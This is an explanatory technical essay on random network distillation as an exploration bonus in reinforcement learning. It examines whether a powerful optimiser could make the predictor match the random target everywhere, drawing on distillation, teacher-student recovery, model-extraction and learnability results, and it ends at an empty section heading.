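# Random network distillation as an exploration bonus, and whether a strong optimiser could erase its signal

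## What is random network distillation, and how does it score novelty?

Random network distillation (RND) scores how unfamiliar an input is to a neural network. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* as a way to make game-playing agents explore, and researchers have since also used it to check whether an input resembles a given body of data. RND uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the inputs seen so far. After some training, the predictor does this well on inputs like those it has trained on and badly on others, and the size of the mismatch is the novelty score. The method therefore depends on the predictor staying inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs, and the 2018 paper raises the concern that a powerful enough optimiser might find a predictor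 that matches the target on every input.

### Sparse reward and the exploration bonus

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. The designer decides what earns reward, and often the only natural choice gives reward rarely, such as one point at the end of a maze and nothing before it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this sparse reward. The reward is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches a goal it did not know about.

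The usual example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through a series of rooms, collecting keys and dodging traps. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that acts at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million. Many training methods explore with little more than this kind of randomness. They usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. Murphy points out that such an agent tends to dither, changing course from step to step, so it rarely completes a long, purposeful detour.

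An exploration bonus is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If e is the task reward and i the bonus, the agent trains on r = e + i, or on r = e + βi, where β sets the weight of the bonus, as in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025). The bonus gives the agent something to learn from long before it earns any task reward. It also changes the problem, because the agent now maximises r rather than e alone. For that reason, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as one requirement for a good bonus that it fade to zero once the agent knows how its surroundings behave. Fading is therefore not a defect in itself, but it is a problem if the bonus fades in places the agent has never been.

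### Counting visits

When an environment has a modest number of distinct states, a program can count the agent's visits to each one. The bonus for a state visited n times can be 1/n or 1/√n. Both equal 1 on the first visit, but by the 100th, 1/n has dropped to 0.01 and 1/√n only to 0.1.

The error in an average of n observations shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a bonus of that size matches the agent's remaining uncertainty about the state. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites an older algorithm by Strehl and Littman that adds β/√n for every state-action pair and has a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. It also cites a result by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus stays below a fixed multiple of 1/n can have the usual guarantee of near-optimal behaviour, because the bonus shrinks too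 quickly for the agent to learn enough.

Visit counts stop being useful when the agent almost never sees the same state twice. A game screen shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels still contains 7,056 numbers, and moving an enemy one pixel to the left makes it a different screen. Nearly every state then has a count of zero and earns the full bonus, so the agent learns nothing about where to go. It needs a measure of novelty that generalises across similar screens.

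Bellemare and colleagues derived one, the pseudo-count, from a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a screen x, and ρ′ the probability it gives x after training on x once more. If the model behaved like a tally with N visits to x out of n in total, then ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations gives N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). For a given ρ, the pseudo-count is lower when the model learns more from another look at the screen. If ρ is 0.02 and one more look raises the probability to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94, so the screen is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196.

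In the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count of a successful crossing was close to zero at the first crossing and stayed below that of the starting position throughout, as it should. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true number of visits. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images. The approach works, but Burda and colleagues objected that such bonuses are hard to run across the many parallel games that modern training uses.

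### Predicting the next observation, and the noisy TV

Another family of bonuses uses the error of a network that receives the current observation and action and predicts the next observation or some features of it. The error is low where the agent has been often, because the network has trained on similar data. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) revived it for deep networks.

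A prediction-error bonus can help exploration a great deal. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

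The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough time. The experiment was a literal version of a thought experiment called the "noisy TV" problem. A network can't learn to predict the next random channel, so its prediction error never goes away, and an agent rewarded for that error can keep earning reward forever by staying in front of the screen.

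A coin toss is a numerical example of this. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. In a corridor that the agent can learn to predict perfectly, the error falls toward zero. The coin therefore eventually gives the agent a larger bonus than anything it has already explored.

The noisy-TV problem can also occur without a television. Atari experiments often use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous button press so that agents cannot memorise a fixed sequence. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues observed an agent with a prediction-error bonus walking back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Near the doorway, sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would carry the agent across, so the agent kept receiving a bonus there.

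Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, such as not knowing what lies behind a door. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, which no amount of data removes. An exploration bonus should respond to epistemic uncertainty, but raw prediction error combines both.

Researchers had proposed several fixes for the noisy-TV problem before RND. One predicts only those features of the scene that the agent's actions affect, which filters out a television that changes by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fails once the agent can control the television. Schmidhuber's own fix, also from 1991, rewards improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. An agent can't get better at predicting coin flips, so it stops earning reward for watching them. But the program then has to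 measure small improvements in a noisy quantity, and Burda and colleagues judged that methods of this type require too much computation to scale.

### The two networks

RND keeps prediction error as the bonus but changes what is predicted. The target is a fixed, arbitrary function of an observation the agent already has, rather than what happens next.

The target network f takes an observation x and returns a list of k numbers. Its weights are random and stay as they are. The predictor f̂ takes the same observation and also returns k numbers. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the error, trains the predictor on the observations that the agent collects, so as to minimise the average of

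‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

the squared differences between the two lists, summed over the k entries. The same expression for a single observation is the RND error. When an action takes the agent from one observation to the next, the bonus for that step is the RND error on the new observation.

For example, suppose k = 2 and the target network outputs (0.8, −0.3) for a particular screen. Before training on such screens, the predictor outputs (0.1, 0.2). The differences are 0.7 and −0.5, so the bonus is the sum of their squares, 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. After the agent returns several times and the predictor trains on those visits, the predictor outputs (0.7, −0.25). The differences are now 0.1 and −0.05, and the bonus is 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125. This is about a sixtieth of the original bonus, so the agent now does better to explore elsewhere.

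Whether the agent finds novelty elsewhere depends on how the same training affected other screens. The predictor uses one set of weights for all inputs, so each update on the visited screen also changes its output on screens the agent has never reached. Suppose the target output on one of these is (−0.4, 0.6) and the predictor starts at (0.2, 0.1), for an error of 0.61. If training on visited screens shifts the predictor's output to (0.3, 0.0), the error grows to 0.85 and the unseen screen still earns a large bonus. If training shifts the output to (−0.35, 0.55), the error falls to 0.005, and the unseen screen scores as less novel than the one the agent has been visiting. The definition of RND does not rule out this overgeneralisation. The method relies on the empirical observation that networks tend to have much lower errors on examples similar to their training data.

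The target network's outputs have no meaning and no other part of the system uses them, but the predictor's error can still indicate novelty. Burda and colleagues mention earlier work in which the predictor was trained to output zero for every input. Its error still served as an exploration bonus, because a freshly initialised network does not output zero until it is trained to. A random target network does need to preserve enough of the screen to tell places apart. If it maps two different rooms to nearly the same numbers, learning to predict the output for one also lowers the novelty score of the other. This requirement seems easy to meet in Atari games. In the curiosity study by Burda and colleagues, agents that predicted the next screen in terms of random features, with no task reward, scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 70% of the games, compared with 75% for agents using learned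 features.

The bonus was appealing in large part because it takes little compute. Calculating it requires a forward pass through small networks on observations already in memory, and the bonus works with any algorithm that trains a policy.

### The training loop

The 2018 experiments trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small, bounded steps. The whole procedure is as follows.

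1. Before training starts, an agent acts at random for a while, and the program records the mean and standard deviation of every pixel.
2. The current policy plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game. For each step the program passes the new observation through both networks and stores the RND error as the bonus, next to any task reward.
3. The program rescales the bonuses. For each of the two reward streams separately, it works out how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and then combines the results, with a weight of 2 on the task reward and 1 on the bonus.
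4. It updates the running mean and standard deviation of the pixels with the new observations.
5. PPO adjusts the policy, and gradient descent adjusts the predictor on observations from the same batch. Then the loop returns to step 2.

A standard run repeats these steps 30,000 times, for a total of 1.97 billion game frames. The order of the steps matters because the algorithm calculates each observation's bonus before training the predictor on it.

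The predictor trains on only a random share of the observations, which makes the novelty bonus last longer. That share is a quarter with 128 parallel games and about 3% with 1,024. Burda and colleagues did this to keep the predictor's batch the size it would be with 32 games. More games give the policy more experience per update and let it react faster to a bonus, but without this limit they would also let the predictor learn faster, so the bonus would vanish sooner. The policy has to reach these temporary bonuses before they vanish, because they lead it to novel states nearby.

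### Whitening, rescaling and separate value estimates

Before passing an observation to both networks, the program subtracts each pixel's running mean and divides by its running standard deviation (whitening, in the paper's terms), then clips the result to between −5 and 5. For example, a pixel with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 becomes 3 when its value is 90. A pixel with the same mean that has hardly ever changed, with a standard deviation of 2, would become 15 at that value, so it is clipped to 5. Without clipping, a few such pixels could outweigh the rest of the image.

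The target network's weights are frozen, so it cannot adapt to inputs on an awkward scale as an ordinary network can. Burda and colleagues warn that without normalisation its outputs may vary extremely little between observations and so carry little information about the input. The predictor could then do well everywhere by returning a constant, and the RND error would be low on every screen, visited or not. Careless preprocessing could therefore erase the signal even without a powerful optimiser. The policy network, which is trained, simply receives pixel values divided by 255.

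The bonus also has to be rescaled, because raw RND errors differ from game to game and shrink as training goes on. A weight that balances bonus and task reward in one setting would be wrong in another. The program therefore divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, which is the discounted sum of bonuses that follow a given step. It subtracts nothing, so the bonus never becomes negative. The paper does not spell this out, but if the error declines evenly across all states, the harm is limited because the divisor also declines, after some delay. However, rescaling cannot restore differences in error between states once they have disappeared.

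PPO trains a second output alongside the policy, a value estimate of how much reward will follow from the current state. RND uses two value estimates, one for the task reward and one for the bonus, and adds them to get the total value. This is valid because a return is a sum of rewards, so it can be split into the same two parts.

The two streams are split because they should follow different rules. Task reward stops at "game over". If the bonus stopped there too, an agent attempting a dangerous jump toward a secret room would risk losing all its future bonuses, and might become too cautious to try. The return from bonuses therefore continues across games, and the penalty for dying is having to go back through familiar rooms that now earn little bonus. If task reward also continued across games, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The streams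 also have different discount factors. The default for task reward is 0.999, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 37% of its value. The default for the bonus is 0.99, which gives the same 37% at 100 steps.

Burda and colleagues had expected separate estimates to help in their own right, since the task reward stays the same throughout training while the bonus keeps shifting. But when both reward streams stopped at the end of a game, a single estimate did slightly better than two. The reason to use two estimates is that the streams can then be treated differently.

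### Four sources of prediction error

A high prediction error can have several causes, and only one of them is novelty. Burda and colleagues list four:

- **Too little data.** The predictor has seen few examples like this one. This is epistemic uncertainty.
- **Randomness.** The right answer varies even for identical inputs. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and the noisy TV belongs here.
- **Too small a model class.** No setting of the predictor's weights fits the answers, or the input lacks information that the answer depends on.
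- **Failed optimisation.** Good weights exist, but training does not find them.

Of the sources of prediction error, too little training data is the one that signals novelty, and the bonus depends on it. RND is designed to remove two others, which are randomness in the target and a model class too small to fit it. The target network is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output. The designer can also give the predictor an architecture that is able to represent the target network exactly, so the model class is never too small. Other prediction problems remove only one of these two sources. For example, an appendix to the paper tests a bonus from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Its target is also free of randomness, but nothing ensures that the network can fit it.

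Removing the model-class error means ensuring that the predictor can fit the target, so at least one of the predictor's possible settings must copy the target perfectly. The worry about a powerful optimiser starts from this fact. The remaining source of error on the list, failed optimisation, is a nuisance on screens the agent has seen often, because it leaves old places looking new. But on unseen screens, it is part of what keeps the predictor from becoming a perfect copy of the target.

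The protection against randomness also has a limit. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a 30 by 30 grid of cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half of the grid always show the same picture, while cells in the other half show new random pixels on each visit. The agent gathered data for a network that predicts the picture from the cell. They measured that network's final error on the learnable half, over five runs of 35,000 steps.

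| How the agent explored | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| RND, with the cell's position as input | 2.22 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| RND, with the picture as input | 6.84 |
| Plain prediction error | 7.11 |

With the position as its input, RND did slightly better than random movement. With the picture as its input, the noise trapped the agent almost as badly as it did under plain prediction error. The target network was deterministic in both cases, but each noise picture was one of 2²⁰⁰ possible pictures. The predictor therefore had too little data to learn from, since practically every visit produced a new input, and the bonus stayed high. The test is small and its designers were promoting a rival method, but the mechanism is clear. The test also shows that generalisation can help, because the bonus for noise would have disappeared if the predictor had learned to match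 the target on all noise pictures, and the agent would no longer have been trapped.

Even if RND's error tracked novelty perfectly, seeking novelty might not be a good way to explore, because novel experience is not always informative. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring some day. At the start, the agent must choose whether to inspect the machine. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but it permanently turns off a display that shows random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. For a count-based bonus of the 1/√n type, the paper proves that over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips the inspection. Rewards for surprising observations lead to the same choice. The proof applies to RND only by analogy,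 to the extent that RND's error behaves like a count.

### A score to seek and a score to stay near

The RND error, so far used as a bonus for exploration, can also be used as a penalty when a system has to learn from a fixed dataset without collecting more data. A predictor trained on this dataset has a low error on inputs like those in it and, ideally, a high error on other inputs. The error then works as a support score, a measure of how well the data cover a given input. A learning algorithm can subtract it from the reward to keep the agent close to the data. Both uses appear in the title of *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024).

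*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) also uses the RND error to seek novelty, but without training a policy on it. A population of agents acts at random in a simulator, and the program saves their states. At intervals, it takes the surviving agents with the most task reward, selects the one whose state has the highest RND error, and restarts the failed agents from that state. Reward is rare in the games they study, so the RND error often determines the choice. This method avoids the difficulty of training a policy on a bonus that keeps changing, but it does not solve overgeneralisation, because a promising state with a falsely low error still loses to one with a higher error.

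The two uses place different requirements on the score. An exploring agent mainly needs the order to be right, with the less familiar of two reachable states scoring higher. It also keeps collecting data, which corrects some mistakes. If a familiar state scores too high, the agent visits it more and the score falls. But if an unvisited region scores too low, the agent stays away and the predictor never trains there, so the mistake isn't corrected. With a support score, the dataset is fixed, so neither kind of mistake is corrected. The scale also matters, because the penalty has to outweigh whatever reward the learning algorithm wrongly expects from an unfamiliar action. Overgeneralisation can cause an explorer to miss a room, while in the other use it can lead the algorithm to treat an action as safe when the dataset contains no evidence about it.

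## What would it take for the predictor to match the target everywhere?

Right after defining the method, Burda and colleagues raise the objection that a sufficiently powerful optimisation algorithm might find a predictor that imitates the target network perfectly on any input. They note that the target network itself would be such a predictor. They reply with a small test on handwritten digits, in which ordinary gradient descent did not overgeneralise in this way. They do not define "sufficiently powerful", although how far the objection applies depends heavily on what it means.

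The argument has three steps:

1. Some setting of the predictor's weights reproduces the target network exactly.
2. A strong enough optimiser finds that setting, or an equivalent one.
3. The RND error is then zero on every input, visited or not, so the bonus carries no information.

Steps 1 and 3 hold, so step 2 is the one left to examine. Step 1 holds by design, because the designer picks a predictor that can represent the target. Many settings of the predictor's weights match the target exactly, since reordering the hidden neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A single layer of ten neurons already gives 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent settings. Step 3 follows from the definition of the error, but the bonus can fail even without a match everywhere. If the predictor comes close to the target on the screens that the agent could reach next, the bonus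 there is too small to attract the agent, however wrong the predictor may be on an image of pure static.

### Fitting the data and matching elsewhere

The optimiser is trained only on the error at observations the agent has collected. Suppose the target is f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the predictor is f̂(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + bx₂, and x₂ has been 0 in every observation so far. The squared error on an observation is (a − 3)²x₁², which is zero at a = 3 for any value of b, but the predictor matches the target everywhere only if b is also −2. On the unseen input (0, 1), the squared error is (b + 2)², which is 0 if b = −2, 4 if b = 0 and 25 if b = 3. A stronger optimiser can't reduce a training error of zero, and nothing in that error favours b = −2. Gradient descent leaves b at its initial value because changing b doesn't affect the training error.

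A similar thing can happen in a real predictor. Whitening turns a pixel that has stayed at its mean into a 0, and the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. In a fully connected network, the weights attached to that pixel therefore get no gradient and keep their random starting values. When the pixel changes, perhaps in a new room, the predictor and the target multiply it by unrelated numbers and their outputs diverge. This effect is weaker in a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position on the screen, so the rest of the picture trains them.

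With enough coverage, the predictor can fit the data only by copying the target. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem about a teacher (the network to imitate) and a student (the network that imitates it), each with one hidden layer. If the inputs cover the whole space and the student's average error over them is zero, then each hidden neuron of the teacher has at least one duplicate in the student, and the student's other neurons cancel out. The original theorem assumes an activation function without symmetries, and the paper extends the analysis to common activation functions.

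A finite dataset does not meet the coverage condition. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z and so have a kink at z = 0. Martinelli and colleagues note that a trained student can contain neurons whose kink lies outside the range of the data. For example, if every training input x lies between 0 and 1, adding a neuron that outputs max(0, x − 2) changes nothing on the training data but adds 3 to the output at x = 5. For some kinds of random target, there is also a proven lower bound on the average off-data error of any predictor, however it is optimised.

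### Four meanings of "powerful"

| What is stronger | What it changes | Could it produce a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser reaches a lower training loss | The fit on visited inputs improves | Only if the data already determine the target |
| The predictor is larger | Low loss is easier to reach, but more settings fit the data | Only if the data already determine the target |
| The data are more plentiful or better chosen | Fewer wrong settings fit the data | Yes, with enough coverage |
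| The optimiser can read the target's weights | Training becomes unnecessary | Yes, immediately |

Burda and colleagues word the objection in terms of the optimisation algorithm, which suggests that the concern is a lower training loss. But their example of a perfect predictor is the target network itself, which only a program that can read the target's weights could easily find. An optimiser that has only the target's outputs on visited screens must infer its outputs on all other screens.

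A designer could use the stronger options, because the target network is in the same computer's memory and a program can compute its output on any image, including images the game would never show. RND gives a useful signal partly because nobody trains the predictor on such images. An agent that had explored everything would also drive the error to zero everywhere, but by then the bonus would no longer be needed.

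### Students that fail to match their teachers

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. If both have the same architecture, some setting of the student's weights matches the teacher exactly, just as some setting of the predictor's weights in RND matches the target. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured how closely such students match their teachers.

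In one easy case, the teacher was LeNet-5, a small image network trained on 200 handwritten digits. The student trained on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits and up to 697,932 additional images of handwritten characters. With enough of the additional images, the student chose the same class as the teacher on over 99% of test images.

A larger network, ResNet-56, did much worse on photographs from 100 classes. The student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even with the largest training set. With 50,000 synthetic images added, it agreed on only 95% of the images it had trained on. Stanton and colleagues then trained the smaller ResNet-20 for longer. Its agreement with the teacher on training images rose from 78.95% after 300 passes through the data to 83.3% after 5,000. Switching to Adam, another widely used optimiser, made the match worse. In all of these runs,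 some setting of the student's weights would have copied the teacher exactly, but gradient descent did not find it.

This is evidence against step 2, but it provides only limited reassurance about RND. The teachers were trained networks, which may compute more intricate functions than a random one, and the LeNet-5 result shows that gradient descent can copy a small network well with plentiful data. Failing to match the target on the training images would also be a problem for RND, because familiar states would keep earning a bonus as if they were new.

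In the same experiments, a closer fit to the training data did not always bring a closer match on other data. When the training images included rotated, flipped and recoloured versions, a student with its teacher's architecture agreed with it on only 60% of the training images. Yet this scheme gave better agreement on test images than some others under which students fitted their training images more closely. The more varied data made the teacher harder to copy but ruled out more of the wrong answers. More variety did not always help, however, because adding noise images lowered agreement on the test images.

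### Wider students

Stanton and colleagues found that enlarging the student made very little difference when the teacher was a group of networks, but Martinelli and colleagues found that it made a large difference in much smaller networks.

One experiment used 150 teacher networks with one hidden layer and deliberately awkward, checkerboard-like outputs. For a teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of the 20 student networks of the same size trained to match it reached zero error. Students with at least twice as many neurons got close enough for a further procedure to recover the teacher to machine precision. That procedure trains several wide students, keeps only the neurons that recur across them, and fine-tunes the result. With students four times as wide as the teacher, it recovered 118 of the 150 teachers.

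The method also worked on teachers trained on real images. In one test, the teacher was trained to classify digits, and the students saw its outputs only on pictures of clothing. The recovered network had about 11% more neurons than the teacher, but its weight vectors pointed in almost the same directions as the teacher's, with an average cosine distance of 0.0002 (0 means the same direction). A network with nearly correct weights should also give nearly correct outputs on digits, which the students never saw.

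This result is more worrying for RND than the distillation failures. The students trained by gradient descent on inputs not chosen to expose the teacher's weights, and they still learned enough to reconstruct the teacher. An RND target has randomly drawn weights, and Martinelli and colleagues add that shallow teachers with such weights are easy to learn because their weight vectors are nearly at right angles to one another.

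Other conditions also made the teacher easier to match than an RND target. For the 150 constructed teachers, the students trained on a fixed set of 30,000 points with a solver meant to follow the gradient down to machine precision, whereas an RND predictor gets a few updates on each batch before the agent collects the next. The networks were also small. The deepest image teacher had three hidden layers of 30 neurons, and Martinelli and colleagues had to reconstruct it layer by layer because the student's higher layers match the teacher's only at prohibitively low losses. They say the computation needed to reach such losses is the main obstacle to reconstructing larger networks.

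### Choosing the inputs

Security researchers have studied the same problem as a form of theft, in which an attacker tries to recover a network's weights by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack on ReLU networks that exploits the kinks in the network's function, where a ReLU switches on or off.

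The network 2·max(0, 3x − 6) has one input and one neuron. Its slope is 0 below x = 2 and 6 above. An attacker who locates this kink and measures the slope on each side can write the network as 6·max(0, x − 2), which is the same function for every x. With many inputs and neurons, the attacker searches for points where exactly one neuron is at its kink and measures the change in slope along each input direction. This reveals the neuron's incoming weights up to scale and sign. After recovering the first layer, the attacker removes its effect and repeats the procedure on the next.

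| Layer sizes | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The errors apply to every input between 0 and 1, so these are copies in the sense the objection requires. Extracting the 100,480-parameter network took under an hour, but in general the computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed that exponential growth and applied the improved attack to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

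These attacks do not depend on how a network got its weights. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports tests on both untrained and trained networks. In that paper's setting, the attacker sees only the winning class, not the numerical outputs, and the number of queries doubles with each additional neuron.

An algorithm can copy a modest random network, but only under conditions that RND does not meet. Carlini and colleagues assume a known architecture, ReLU activations throughout, 64-bit arithmetic and the ability to submit any input. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the polynomial-time attacks still work only on relatively small or simple networks at high precision, and do not apply to the larger, 16-bit convolutional networks that the paper studies.

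RND has enough examples, but it differs from the attack by Carlini and colleagues in which inputs it sees and what it does with them. In a standard run by Burda and colleagues, the predictor trains on about 120 million observations, or 40 times the queries that Carlini and colleagues needed for their largest network, although an image target can have many more weights. The attacker moves in tiny steps along chosen directions until the slope of the network's output changes. The predictor sees only the screens that play happens to reach, and gradient descent on its errors doesn't search for those changes.

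### A head start toward the target's weights

The predictor could also start with weights close to the target's, rather than exact copies or unrelated random values. Stanton and colleagues tested this by setting the student's initial weights to λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ, where θₜ are the teacher's final weights and θᵣ are random. At λ = 0.25 or less, training settled on a poor match. The outcome changed abruptly at λ = 0.375, where the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher on the training data. The optimiser was the same in each case, so its success depended on the student's initial weights.

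RND never trains the target, so the target keeps its initial random weights. If a programming mistake gave the predictor the same architecture and weights, the error would be zero on every input before the first update. The method therefore works partly because the two networks' weights are drawn independently.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a subliminal learning setting, introduced by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which a teacher and a student network begin with identical weights. The teacher learns to classify digits, and it also has some spare "ghost" outputs that its training ignores. The student then learns to match only the ghost outputs, and only on random noise. Although its training includes no digits or labels, the student classifies digits substantially better than chance.

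Li and colleagues explain this with an idealised case in which teacher and student take one gradient step each. Let g be the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its class scores on a digit, so the scores should move in the direction −g. The student's step on a noise image changes its scores on that digit by approximately −cMMᵀg, where c is a positive constant and the matrix M describes how matching ghost outputs on the noise affects class scores on the digit. The movement along −g is then proportional to gᵀMMᵀg = ‖Mᵀg‖², which cannot be negative. The square appears because both networks start with the same weights. With different starting weights, two unrelated matrices replace M and Mᵀ, and the product can have either sign.

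Imitation on one kind of input can therefore carry over to a very different kind, and such transfer would erase RND's signal. But the guarantee requires student and teacher to start from the same weights, and RND draws its two networks' weights independently. Even a shared start may not be enough. When Stanton and colleagues gave students their teacher's initial weights in the photograph task, the students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, against 77.2% when they started from random weights. The two findings are compatible, because Li and colleagues assume that student and teacher stay close together in weight space, and full training on photographs may move the teacher a long way. Doing better than chance is also much easier than matching a teacher's answers.

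### Are random networks hard to learn?

If no efficient algorithm could learn a random network from examples, step 2 would fail for any practical optimiser. Theorists have proved related hardness results, but their relevance to RND depends on the details.

*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) studies networks whose neurons output +1 or −1, according to the sign of their input. Each random layer pushes different inputs apart. If the cosine of the angle between two inputs is c, its expected value after one layer is (2/π)·arcsin(c). A cosine of 0.9 falls to about 0.71, 0.51 and 0.34 over three layers. After many layers, even similar inputs are almost at right angles, and the random network has almost no correlation with any function a learner might propose.

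From this, Das and colleagues derive a lower bound in the statistical query model, where an algorithm cannot inspect individual examples and receives only averages over the data, accurate to within some tolerance. They say the model covers gradient descent. The number of queries such an algorithm needs to beat guessing by any fixed margin grows exponentially with depth. The bound doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about computation, but it applies only to algorithms of this type. For ReLU networks, Das and colleagues conjectured the key step but could not prove it. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) later proved a bound, also exponential in depth, for other activation functions, including ReLU.

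Their experiments gave similar results. Each teacher had 512 inputs and between 2 and 20 layers of 50 neurons, and produced 10 million labelled examples. The students were designed with knowledge of the teacher's architecture. They separated the two classes almost perfectly for shallow teachers but did no better than guessing for deep ones. With sigmoid neurons the drop was sudden, from a score of 0.95 out of 1 at depth 11 to 0.5, the score for guessing, at greater depths. Doubling the student's width did not help.

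RND targets usually have only a few layers, so they fall in the range where students succeeded. A much deeper target of this type would be a poor choice anyway. If it mapped two nearly identical screens to unrelated outputs, training the predictor on one would not reduce its error on the other, and the agent would keep getting a bonus in familiar rooms each time an enemy moved by a pixel.

Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, studied shallow networks with n inputs, one random layer of about log²n ReLU neurons, and an output that sums the neurons and clips the total to between 0 and 1. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the average squared error down to 0.1 on every input distribution for most draws of the weights. In their setting, an adversary picks the input distribution after seeing the weights. This is an important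 difference from a game, whose screens have no connection with the target network.

The proof assumes that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute. A K-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each satisfied when at least one of its K conditions on true-or-false variables holds. With enough clauses, a random formula almost certainly has no solution. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every power d there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish random formulas with n variables and nᵈ clauses from formulas that have a solution.

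Daniely and Vardi's assumption differs from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms take time 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), which is slightly less than exponential but still far from polynomial. They don't contradict Daniely and Vardi's assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and the bounds in the statistical query model don't depend on either assumption. For K = 3, the best polynomial-time methods that Daniely and Vardi cite need about n^1.5 clauses. Chan and Xu (2026) give the same threshold for a stronger form of refutation in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*.

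The later paper *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn random networks of any constant depth to within any fixed error, for every distribution of inputs on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the input dimension. The algorithm can be ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network. This is consistent with the earlier hardness result, which allows inputs so large that the typical signal into a hidden neuron grows with n, whereas the later theorem keeps that signal constant. A shallow RND target with standard random weights and whitened observations is closer to the learnable case.

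All of these theorems measure error on fresh inputs from the same distribution as the training data. RND needs this kind of learnability, since the bonus must fade on new views of familiar rooms, but it does not imply that the predictor will be right about unfamiliar ones. The proof by Daniely, Srebro and Vardi suggests how the predictor could be right about those too without being an exact copy of the target. The proof works because a random network of constant depth is close to a polynomial of low degree, and simple functions leave less room for error off the data. A linear function of 7,056 pixels has 7,057 coefficients, so 7,057 screens that vary in every possible direction would determine it everywhere. If much of a target's output is linear, a predictor that learns the linear part could be fairly accurate on screens it has never seen. However, the screens of one game vary in far fewer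 directions, and the data do not constrain the predictor in the remaining ones.

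## Could any predictor, however it was found, remove the error on unseen inputs?

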